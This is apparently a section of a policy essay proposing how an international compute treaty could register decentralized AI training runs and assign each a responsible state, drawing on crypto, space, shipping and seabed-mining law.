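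People who intend to join an illegal run are unlikely to declare it. The duty would still help D, because failing to declare would itself be an offense. D could penalize an undeclared operator without proving how much computation the other contributors had performed, or that the operator knew the total.

Payments provide an independent check on registration. Since January 2026, crypto exchanges in the European Union have had to collect information on their customers' transactions for tax authorities. These records can show that someone sold a network's tokens, but not whether they earned the tokens by training a model or bought them. Unpaid volunteers leave no payment records, so a state with many of them would have to concentrate on the coordinator.

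### When a group of token holders is a legal person

A state can give orders to a company that coordinates a training run, but the organizers may claim that only a protocol controls the run. Financial regulators have dealt with similar claims from cryptocurrency businesses.

bZeroX ran software that let users bet on cryptocurrency prices. The company held digital keys that allowed it to change the code, suspend trading and direct users' funds. In August 2021 it transferred control to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group whose members vote on decisions, usually in proportion to the tokens they hold. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the business beyond the reach of American law.

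The regulator sued the group, by then called Ooki DAO, for trading without registration and failing to check its customers' identities. In *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, and therefore as a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. Its token holders controlled the business by voting on how to use the keys. Some had voted while in the United States, which helped give the court jurisdiction.

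The judge imposed a penalty of $643,542 for three violations and ordered the website shut down. According to the CFTC (2023), the order also applies to companies that host the site or register its domain name. The judge thought closing the site might be the only way to make his ban on further violations effective. The equivalent for an open training run would be to close the storage accounts, the public code and the website that tells contributors how to join.

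Ooki DAO is a limited precedent because the group never appeared in court, so the judge assumed the regulator's allegations were true and made no detailed findings of fact. Four outside organizations disputed the legal status of DAOs but barely contested the facts.

It is also uncertain who belongs to such an association. *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*, by the law firm Ifrah Law, quotes the regulator's view that token holders who vote have voluntarily joined the group. A validator that chooses which updates enter a model resembles a voting member. An ordinary contributor only trains on the assigned text and accepts the validator's choices. A prosecutor could argue that contributors have also formed a group with a common objective, but they have much less control than Ooki's voters had.

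A network could avoid this uncertainty by creating a legal body in advance. Since July 2024, Wyoming has allowed groups of at least 100 members to form a decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, which can own property, sign contracts and appear in court. A treaty state could require a similar body for any large open run. The state should also require insurance, because the body may have no money to pay compensation, and a named person who can stop the run in practice.

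### Software that nobody can change

Tornado Cash mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. It uses smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain. When the US Treasury sanctioned these programs, the developers had already permanently given up the power to change some of them.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the unchangeable programs of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer. Sanctions law allowed the Treasury to block property, and the court found that the programs were not property because nobody could control them or prevent others from using them. The judges accepted the Treasury's concern about money laundering as legitimate and suggested that Congress might update the law. Levin, McDonald and colleagues call the decision significant in *Fifth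 Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

The ruling concerns the meaning of "property" in American sanctions law, so it does not excuse people who write or operate such software from other duties. In *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the law firm BCLP also expects the ruling to have limited reach, because many DAOs keep some control over their networks.

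The coordinators of recent open runs kept such control too. Covenant AI adjusted the learning rates during training, and three people held the keys for Bittensor's upgrades. But a future developer might launch a run and then give up every means of changing it. The duty to register should therefore begin before launch, when the developer can still decide not to start or can add a way to stop the run.

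### Control, influence and full decentralization

Under October 2021 guidance from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, a decentralized financial program is not itself a regulated service provider. Its creators, owners or operators may be, if they keep "control or sufficient influence" over the service. Governments can consider who profits from the service and who can change its settings, and they do not have to accept the operators' own description of it as decentralized. If they find nobody in control, they may require a regulated company to take part.

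Pluralis would clearly meet this test, since it admitted every contributor and operated machines the run needed. Covenant AI probably would as well, because it chose the data and changed the settings. The leading validator would have a weaker defense than an ordinary contributor. A storage company such as Cloudflare could interrupt a run but did not influence the training, so treating it as a coordinator would apply the test too broadly.

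The word "sufficient" is open to interpretation, and FATF's own reviews have found that national regulators struggle to identify the people who qualify. A compute treaty could be more precise by listing the kinds of control that require a person to register, such as the ability to change a training run's settings, select updates or halt the run.

According to recital 22 of the European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, the regulation covers services that are partly decentralized, but not those provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary". Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not create rules, and the regulation does not define full decentralization. Its rules for crypto service companies have applied since December 2024, and the last transitional periods for existing companies ended in July 2026.

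A similar exemption in a compute treaty would reward developers for removing every means of stopping a run. Negotiators could avoid this by forbidding contributors in treaty states to join a large run that has no registered coordinator. The authorities would still have no one who could halt a fully decentralized run, but host states would have a clear reason to disconnect the contributors they find.

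### Providers and developers in AI law

Existing AI laws also have to assign responsibility for models with many makers. The EU AI Act defines the provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. For joint projects, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider, although the provider may be the collaboration as a whole, depending on the circumstances.

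As a guide, the Commission regards a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and generates text. Covenant AI launched the run and released the model under its own name, so it, rather than the people who supplied processors, would be the provider if it placed the model on the EU market. Someone who later modified the model would become the provider of the new version if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, in this case 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

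The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but the definition of a provider fits finished models better than training runs in progress. A coordinator that trained a model above a treaty's ceiling and never offered it in the EU might never become a provider. B would need a duty that applied from the start of training, wherever the coordinator planned to release the model.

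California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, comes closer to this. It has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers who have trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one. A coordinator that started a run would not be exempt just because others finished it. But the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, about 200 times the training compute of Covenant-72B, so the law does not yet affect any known open run.

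The definition also requires that the developer has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. A coordinator could argue that the contributors used the computing power, and each contributor could reply that it used only a small part. The law has no rule for counting processors that many people supply to one model. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must consider whether to update the definition, and it could settle the question then.

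A treaty could combine the Californian starting point with FATF's control test. It would define a coordinator as anyone who starts a run or can change or stop it, whoever owns the processors. Several people might qualify, and each would have to register, name the others, give B an address for legal orders and describe the controls they held. B could compare this description with what happened during training and identify a false declaration if, for example, a company changed settings it had said it could not change.

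The register would also need to record changes of control. Under such a rule, Covenant AI would have had to report leaving Subnet 3, and Jacob Steeves would have had to register before starting the Teutonic project there. Their dispute over who really controlled Bittensor shows why the authorities should be able to question a declaration and demand evidence.

### Privacy and the burden on small contributors

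Registration would create lists of people who train AI models and places where expensive chips are kept. Criminals could steal the lists, and governments could use them to harass opponents. If an official matched a name to a blockchain registration, every payment to that registration would become visible.

Limits on what governments collect, share and keep would reduce these risks. Chip-hour reports do not need to include a customer's data or code. National agencies could keep contributors' names and send the technical body only hardware records, releasing a name to another state only after a specific warning. They could also delete the records of lawful contributors after a fixed period. These limits would not protect a contributor whose own government was determined to misuse the information.

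Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the agreement's powers to track chips and researchers. To prevent this, they propose shared international controls, narrow legal powers and transparency. They also argue that continuing the present race is more dangerous, because one to ten people might control superintelligence. That argument depends on their prediction about superintelligence, so it is less persuasive when applied to volunteers training a translation model with a small fraction of the computation that leading companies use.

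Registration would burden some owners much more than others. Updating a list every 90 days is routine administration for a cloud company, but a laboratory with its own B200 server might have to move it to a declared facility. Few individuals would be affected, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Halving the limit would affect more universities and small companies. A treaty could ease the transition by starting with the largest owners, as Scher and colleagues suggest. In their example, clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents would have ten days to register, and those above 10,000 would have another thirty.

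Exempting home users is fairer and easier to enforce than requiring everyone to register, but D would not know about most contributors to a network of gaming graphics cards.

### Open networks as a counterweight

Supporters of decentralized training want an alternative to a few powerful AI companies. Kryś and colleagues write that cheap, collectively owned models could protect individuals and countries from losing economic and political power. Contributors could also train on private data without handing it to a central company, and countries could cooperate on a model while keeping their data at home. Much of this benefit could disappear if the network needs approval from the governments it is meant to counterbalance.

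Registration need not stop a network from being permissionless. A contributor could file a declaration and start work without waiting for approval. The network would remain open to anyone who met the technical requirements, although contributors would no longer be anonymous to their governments. To keep registration from becoming a requirement for permission, a treaty could forbid governments to refuse a complete declaration for a lawful run.

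The compute ceiling itself is harder to reconcile with the hope for a counterweight. It would also stop companies from training larger models, but they could keep using the ones they already had, and an open network starting from scratch could not catch up. The network could still use large models whose developers have published the parameters, and train them further within the post-training limit. This would preserve some competition, but only if companies had released good models before the treaty.

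Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralized AI is beneficial overall, but they suggest that governments may not need to intervene if open networks remain well behind the leading companies and society develops adequate defenses. That is a good argument against strict registration at the networks' current scale, unless a treaty's parties have concluded that even models of that size are too dangerous.

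### Whether governments can supervise general computing

Critics can reasonably doubt that governments could supervise every consumer graphics card. Scher and colleagues also say in their draft that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would be morally undesirable in any case. They propose restricting large clusters now and preventing research that would make small ones dangerous.

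How long that answer would last depends on how quickly training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall at the same rate to provide the same protection. It would reach the level of a single RTX 4090 in about four years. Barnett cites estimates as high as a 60-fold reduction per year, at which the same decline would take little more than one year. Research restrictions might slow this progress, but they would be difficult to enforce.

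Barnett accepts that governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden hardware to be the first part of the system to fail, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings.

Registering data center servers like those that Covenant AI required is still worthwhile despite these limits. According to Barnett, hardware that spreads too widely may be impossible to bring back under control, so a register would be more complete if governments started it early. Registering coordinators could remain useful for longer, because an open network needs someone to write and launch its software even if every contributor uses a home computer. But if a single card were enough to train a dangerous model, its owner would not need a network, so there might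 be no validator or coordinator to register.

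## Registering the run and giving it a responsible state

With registers of hardware, contributors and coordinators, State D would know which machines to switch off and State B would know which company to give orders to. The registers would not settle which state must answer to the others for the run as a whole. A treaty could settle this by requiring every run above a set size to have a state of registry, which would enter the run in its register and accept defined duties for it.

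I have found no published proposal of this kind for AI, although several come close. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes national registers of AI models, and notes that company registration already gives the authorities a named agent who can receive legal papers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify their own government before a frontier training run and perhaps eventually obtain its approval. *OHGOOD* proposes registering chips and their owners, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes registering AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf.

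The closest text to a rule for registering training runs and giving each a responsible state is Article IV of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An international agency would approve training runs, and "the Party" would give the agency copies of the model during training. "The Party" refers to a single state, which is a problem for open networks because six states might host the same run.

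The scheme below therefore combines rules from existing treaties on space objects, ships and deep seabed mining. All three deal with private activities beyond any state's territory.

### Space objects

Space law departs furthest from the general rule that private conduct is not attributed to the state. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, reprinted in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* (2008), makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, even when private companies carry them out. The "appropriate" state must authorize these companies and supervise them continually.

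The 1972 Liability Convention determines who pays for damage. A "launching State" is a state that launches an object or procures its launch, or whose territory or facility is used for the launch. It is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim does not have to prove fault. For damage to another state's object in space, it is liable only if it or someone it is responsible for was at fault. States that launch an object together, including a state that only provides the launch site, are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them. The state that pays can seek a contribution from the others.

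If a compute treaty copied this definition and treated every place where training happens as a launch site, all five treaty states in the example run would be launching States, and even the smallest host could face a claim for the full damage. The rule is tolerable for rockets because a government can hardly overlook a launch pad, but a compute treaty would also apply it to states hosting only a few graphics cards, which are easy to overlook.

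The 1975 Registration Convention is a better starting point. When several states launch a space object together, they must choose one of them to register it. This state of registry gives the United Nations the names of the launching States, an identifying number, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's general function, which are entered in a public register. Under the Outer Space Treaty, it also keeps jurisdiction and control over the object. The other launching States remain liable for damage even though they did not register the object.

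The Convention does not say what happens if the launching states fail to choose. In 2007 the UN General Assembly recommended that the state whose territory or facility was used should contact the others. It also recommended that governments encourage launch companies to advise their customers to contact the appropriate states about registration. Both recommendations would suit training runs, which also depend on commercial services and may have no obvious home state.

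### Ships and flags of convenience

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it is entitled to fly, usually because it is on that state's register. On the high seas, the flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over the ship, with few exceptions. In return, the state must effectively control the ship in administrative, technical and social matters. The handbook *Ship Registration* notes that this principle is difficult to enforce.

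Each state decides which ships it will register, but the Convention requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, a term it does not define. In the *Saiga* case of 1999, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines took Guinea to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) for seizing a tanker that flew the Vincentian flag. Guinea argued that it did not have to recognize the tanker's nationality because the genuine link was missing. The tribunal rejected this argument, holding that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties, not to let other states challenge a registration. A government that suspects poor control can report the facts to the flag state, which must investigate.

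Shipowners can therefore choose where to register. A flag of convenience is a registry that accepts foreign-owned ships and imposes lighter requirements than traditional maritime states. More than 70 percent of the world's merchant fleet, by carrying capacity, uses one. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025) argues that this is less alarming than it once seemed, because small states such as the Marshall Islands have proved able to control large foreign-owned fleets. He is more concerned about "flags of deceit", whose registries knowingly shelter the aging tankers that carry sanctioned oil. A private company in the United Arab Emirates ran Gabon's registry, for example, and by 2024 these tankers had made it the fastest-growing by tonnage. He concludes that other states may refuse to recognize the exclusive jurisdiction of a flag state that is plainly unwilling to control its ships.

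Unlike a ship on the high seas, every processor in a training run is on some state's territory, and that state can order it offline even if the run is registered elsewhere. A compute treaty should preserve this power by not giving the state of registry exclusive jurisdiction. Registering in a lax state would then protect a coordinator much less than flying a lax state's flag protects a tanker's owner.

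### Sponsors of deep seabed mining

A private company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a state to sponsor it. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), explains the sponsoring state's obligations.

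The company needs sponsorship from its state of nationality. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, it needs that state's sponsorship too. Sponsorship is a deliberate decision that no state is required to make, so nationality and control are not enough in themselves.

A sponsor has a "responsibility to ensure" that the contractor follows the rules. The Chamber read this as an obligation of conduct, so the sponsor must make its best possible efforts. Greater risk requires more effort, and the effort required may change as scientific knowledge develops. The sponsor must adopt laws and administrative measures and keep them under review. A private agreement with the contractor cannot replace them because other states could not check it or rely on it.

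A sponsor is liable for damage its contractor causes only if the sponsor neglected its own duties and that neglect is proved to have caused the damage. Sponsors of the same contractor are jointly and severally liable, but a sponsor pays nothing if the contractor has already covered the full loss. If a contractor cannot pay and its sponsor was diligent, part of the loss may go uncompensated. The Chamber suggested a trust fund for such cases.

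ITLOS also considered a sponsoring state that neglects its duties without causing damage. The mining treaty's liability rules do not apply to such a state, but it is still responsible under customary law. A compute treaty would also need to hold such a state responsible, because a run can exceed the ceiling without harming anyone.

This standard suits a state of registry better than absolute liability does. B can pass laws, check the coordinator's figures and order it to stop, but it has no power over contributors in A. If B had to pay for everything they did, it would have good reason to refuse to register any open run.

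### Which runs need a state, and which state

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval and monitoring starting at 10²² FLOP. That threshold is also a workable trigger for registration. It would cover Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, but also many modest projects. A model with one billion parameters reaches 10²² FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 2,800 H100-hours, or about $8,400 at an assumed $3 per hour.

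A two-level register would spare these projects most of the work. Between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, the coordinator would file a short entry that takes effect at once. Above 10²³ FLOP, it would need a full entry, and the state of registry would have to supervise the run. At its constant speed, the six-state network would reach the higher level, a tenth of its permitted total, after seven and a half days. A coordinator would file before training if it expected the run to pass either level, and otherwise before the run passed one.

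The coordinator would apply to its home state. If another state's nationals effectively control the coordinator from abroad, that state would also have to accept the run, as under the seabed rule. If coordinators in several states share control, as they probably did in Covenant-72B, those states would choose which of them is the state of registry. The best choice is usually the state whose coordinator can stop the run.

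Negotiators would have to decide whether a state may refuse to sponsor a run. States may refuse to sponsor seabed projects, but if a compute treaty allowed the same, a lawful project that no government liked would become illegal for lack of a sponsor. The treaty could instead require the coordinator's home state to accept any complete application for a run that will stay below the ceiling. *If Anyone Builds It* treats 30 days without a reply as approval, unless the agency asks for more time, and the treaty could apply a similar rule to full entries. B would have to answer only for its own diligence, though it might object that it never chose the project. D already owes the same diligence for contributors it did not choose.

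### The entry and the shutdown test

The public entry can be as brief as the one for a satellite. It should give the state of registry, a run number, the starting date, the model's parameters, the planned tokens, the expected total and the current tally. If the run continues an older model, the entry must also give that model's earlier compute. The coordinator would privately tell the state of registry which controls it holds, which storage companies it uses and where it knows contributors are located.

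The contributors' software should carry the run number, digitally signed by the state of registry. A volunteer's computer could then check the entry automatically before starting work.

Seabed contractors must guarantee that they have the money and technical ability to obey emergency orders promptly. A shutdown test is a practical equivalent for training runs. Before a run passes 10²³ FLOP, the state of registry would order the coordinator to pause it for an hour and check whether updates stop entering the model. Pluralis could have passed by shutting down its machines in the first stage. Covenant AI might have needed the leading validator's help, so the two would have had to agree on a procedure in advance.

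### The running tally and notice to host states

The coordinator would publish the tally at fixed intervals, and the state of registry would check it. Host states need a warning early enough to find their contributors and disconnect them. The latest safe point depends on the network's speed:

notice level = ceiling − FLOP per day × (days between reports + days that hosts need to act)

The six-state network performs 1.33 × 10²² FLOP per day. With weekly reports and five days for the hosts to act, the notice level is

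10²⁴ − 1.33 × 10²² × 12 = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The run reaches this level on day 63. If the network were twice as fast, B would have to give notice at 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP. A state of registry should therefore recalculate the level whenever many new contributors join.

At the notice level, the coordinator would have to confirm that it will stop below the ceiling. If it refused or did not reply, B would tell every party to disconnect its contributors. Notice has to go to all parties because there may be nobody who knows every host. B would include addresses and account details in its notices to states where it had identified contributors.

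### Transfers, withdrawals and runs that nobody registers

Owners sometimes sell satellites in orbit. In 2007, the General Assembly recommended that the state of registry report the date of a change in supervision and the new owner or operator. For training runs, this report should be compulsory, because control can pass to a team in another country within days. A transfer would take effect only when the new state had accepted the run and its full tally, and until then the old state would keep its duties.

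A state could withdraw from a run after giving notice, for example because the coordinator had lied to it. The coordinator would then have to find another eligible state or stop. The withdrawing state would still be responsible for any neglect before it withdrew. ITLOS took a similar view of seabed sponsors, whose liability can continue after the exploration phase ends.

Some coordinators will hide or refuse to file. If the parties can identify such a coordinator, its home state should automatically become the state of registry, with a duty to make it register or stop. If they cannot, or if the coordinator is outside the treaty, the party known to host the largest share of the run would open a provisional entry, estimate the tally from public records and notify the other parties. It could also ask states with better monitoring for help, as the Registration Convention allows when a country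 cannot identify a space object that has damaged it.

The provisional state would not be responsible for the coordinator's conduct, because it could not give the coordinator orders. Heavier duties would also punish the government that had looked hardest for contributors in its territory and therefore knew that it hosted the most.

### Forbidding work for unregistered runs

Registration alone would bind only coordinators who cooperate. The treaty would be stronger if every party also forbade people and companies under its jurisdiction to supply processors or services to any run above 10²² FLOP that has no valid entry. The seabed system has a similar rule, under which a private company without a sponsor is not eligible to mine.

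The ban removes a recurring difficulty in the six-state example. Under the ceiling alone, a contributor's work is lawful until the whole run passes 10²⁴ FLOP on day 75, and D cannot tell from within its own territory when that happens. Under the ban, work for an unregistered run becomes unlawful once the total passes 10²² FLOP, about 18 hours after the start. D would only have to check whether the run was registered and had reached that trigger, without calculating its own share.

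The contributors' conduct would still be private, and D would answer only for its own lack of diligence in enforcing the ban.

The ban would also make it illegal to join some runs that never come near the ceiling. A volunteer project using 5 × 10²³ FLOP in total could become unlawful because its organizers had not registered it. To keep penalties proportionate, a treaty could allow late registration and punish contributors only if they continued after a public warning. Hobbyists who joined a small project that later grew would then have time to leave.

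### The six-state run under the register

If the company in B applied honestly to train with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, B would have to refuse. Contributors in A to E could not join, and B would be in breach if it accepted the run anyway.

The register is more useful if the company first declares a total of 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose it announces on day 63 that it will continue to 1.2 × 10²⁴. B orders it to stop, the company refuses, and B notifies the other parties. Five days later, the hosts have disconnected all contributors in the treaty states, and the run has used 9.07 × 10²³ FLOP. The machines in F on their own would need another 175 days to reach the ceiling. If the hosts missed a tenth of the machines on their territory, the remaining network would reach it in about 51 days.

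| State | Duties | Conduct that would put it in breach |
|---|---|---|
| B, as state of registry | Check the plan and the tally, order the company to stop, notify the parties | Accepting a plan above the ceiling, leaving the tally unchecked or failing to give the order |
| A to E, as hosts | Make reasonable efforts to find contributors and disconnect them after notice | Ignoring the notice or having no law that allows disconnection |
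| F | None under the treaty | None |

B appears twice because it also hosts a quarter of the run. If a later user of the model caused damage, B's share of the cost would depend on the treaty's allocation rule and on proof that B's own neglect contributed to it.

### A run with no coordinator

If a run has no coordinator, its software developers could apply to register it before launch, but it would fail the shutdown test because nobody could pause it. No state should accept a full entry for it. The run would remain unregistered, and contributing to it would become illegal in every treaty state once it passed the trigger for registration.

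This would give governments a rule to enforce in the case of the 300 people in 40 countries, where the average national share is far below the ceiling. Under the ban, every treaty state among the 40 would have to act once the whole run reached 10²² FLOP, less than 1 percent of its eventual size. Each would be responsible for its own contributors, but still no state would be responsible for the whole run.

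Shipping lawyers face a related question about vessels whose navigation depends on software. Opinio Juris' *Is the Captain a Code?* (2026) argues that a flag state cannot use technological opacity as a legal defense when it cannot, or chooses not to, audit an algorithm. The same reasoning would count against a government that registered a run without understanding who could stop it. But the argument presupposes a flag state, and a run has no equivalent until a state accepts it.

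Developers could avoid the ban by giving someone the power to stop the run. For example, contributors' machines might accept updates only while a short-lived credential remained valid, much as Pluralis's machines did. Contributors could remove the check from their own copies of the software, but training with the altered version would be a new, unregistered run. The developers would also give up independence from central authority, which was their reason for building such a network.

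### Lax registries and false tallies

Registries might compete by scrutinizing applicants less, because each state would keep any fees it charged for entries while all parties would bear the risk of poor supervision. ITLOS worried about sponsors "of convenience" for the same reason, and held that developing and developed countries have the same general responsibility for their contractors.

Limiting registration to the coordinator's home state would help only a little, because founding a company abroad can be quick and cheap. Requiring a named person in the state of registry who can stop the run would create a stronger link. Governments should also be careful about outsourcing the registry. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes registers for AI agents, would let a state appoint an accredited outside operator, but only one that is independent of AI companies and owes duties to a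 court or regulator. Independence from AI companies would not have solved Gabon's problem, because a registry can also earn more in fees by supervising laxly.

If a registry proved unwilling to supervise its runs, the parties could vote to suspend recognition of its entries. Work for those runs would then fall under the ban. A collective vote is safer than leaving the decision to each government, which might use it to obstruct a rival's lawful research. Coordinators should also have time to move to another eligible state.

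False tallies are harder to correct, because the notice depends on them. If the company reported only 80 percent of the true total, its tally would not reach the notice level until almost day 79, when the run had already used 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run like Covenant-72B, B could check part of the arithmetic by applying the selected updates to a saved copy of the model and seeing whether the result matched the next saved copy. This would show which updates entered the model but not how much training produced each one, so B would also have to compare the claimed number of tokens with the length of each round and the speed of known machines.

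A coordinator could secretly train a second model while keeping its registered run within the limit. The second run would not appear in the register, so host states would have to find it through inspections, informants or the companies that served it.

### Hosts outside the treaty and copies of the model

If the company moved to F and registered its run there, the treaty states would not recognize the registration, so their residents could not take part. F's existing machines would need more than five years to reach the ceiling from scratch. This protection would weaken if contributors moved their chips to F, and largely disappear if F were a major host of data centers.

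Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states, using security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, economic sanctions. The run register depends on the same optimistic assumption, because it can isolate a small state that stays out but not a large one that wants to train such models.

A new group that continues training from a published copy of a closed run should have to file a new entry in the register. The register could identify the copy by its digital fingerprint, but even slight further training changes the fingerprint. Investigators would then have to compare the parameters, which remain similar after light training unless someone deliberately disguises them.

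For models that predate the treaty, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, the register could cover only later training.

The original state of registry should not be responsible for strangers who use an old copy, but it would be responsible for its own neglect if it had let the coordinator publish a copy trained above the ceiling.

### Storage companies, hosting sites and token exchanges

Open runs depend on businesses that do no training themselves but have offices and assets, so treaty states can bind them more easily than anonymous contributors. The General Assembly's recommendation about launch companies suggests a light duty to tell customers that large runs need a registry entry. The ban on services would also require these businesses to stop serving a run when the authorities identify it as unregistered.

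| Intermediary | What it could do | What it would miss | Cost to lawful research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage company | Close accounts that a government notice identifies | Files that contributors exchange directly or keep in other countries | A mistaken closure could halt a lawful run |
| Model hosting site | Ask for a run number, or a statement that training stayed below the trigger | Copies on private servers and file-sharing networks | A short form for each newly trained model |
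| Token exchange | Refuse to exchange tokens traced to an unregistered run | Unpaid volunteers and trades outside exchanges | Frozen payments if the tracing is wrong |

A storage company should not have to search its customers' files. Each contributor to Covenant-72B uploaded an update of about 2 gigabytes, after compression, every 21 minutes, but backups and video archives can produce similar traffic. A company that tried to detect training would have to monitor many innocent customers, and contributors could defeat the monitoring by encrypting their uploads. A more reasonable rule would require the company to act within a few days of a notice that names particular accounts.

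Model hosting sites can do more in advance, because developers usually describe their models when they publish them. A site could estimate the approximate compute from the number of parameters and training tokens and ask for a run number only above the trigger, so most small models would not need one. But this check comes after training, so it would mainly make a model from an unregistered run harder to distribute, not prevent the run.

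Token exchanges have the least precise control. They could stop trading a network's token, but Bittensor's main token serves 128 subnets, most of which are unrelated to the run. Refusing payments to identified contributors would be fairer, but it requires evidence linking an exchange customer to a registration number in the run.

All three kinds of company might protect themselves by refusing all open training projects, even registered ones. To prevent this, a treaty could exempt a company from punishment if it relied on the public register in good faith. It could also require governments to give reasons for a notice, allow a quick appeal and compensate lawful projects whose accounts they closed by mistake. The ban on services should not cover publishing research papers or general-purpose training software, which many lawful projects share.

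Delay may burden small teams more than paperwork does. Pluralis-8B trained for 40 days, so a 30-day wait for approval would have made the project 75 percent longer. At 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, however, Pluralis-8B would need only the short entry and could start immediately. Covenant-72B would need a full entry, weekly reports and a shutdown test. A funded startup could probably manage these duties, but a volunteer group with no staff might have to keep its run below 10²³ FLOP or find a university to act as coordinator.
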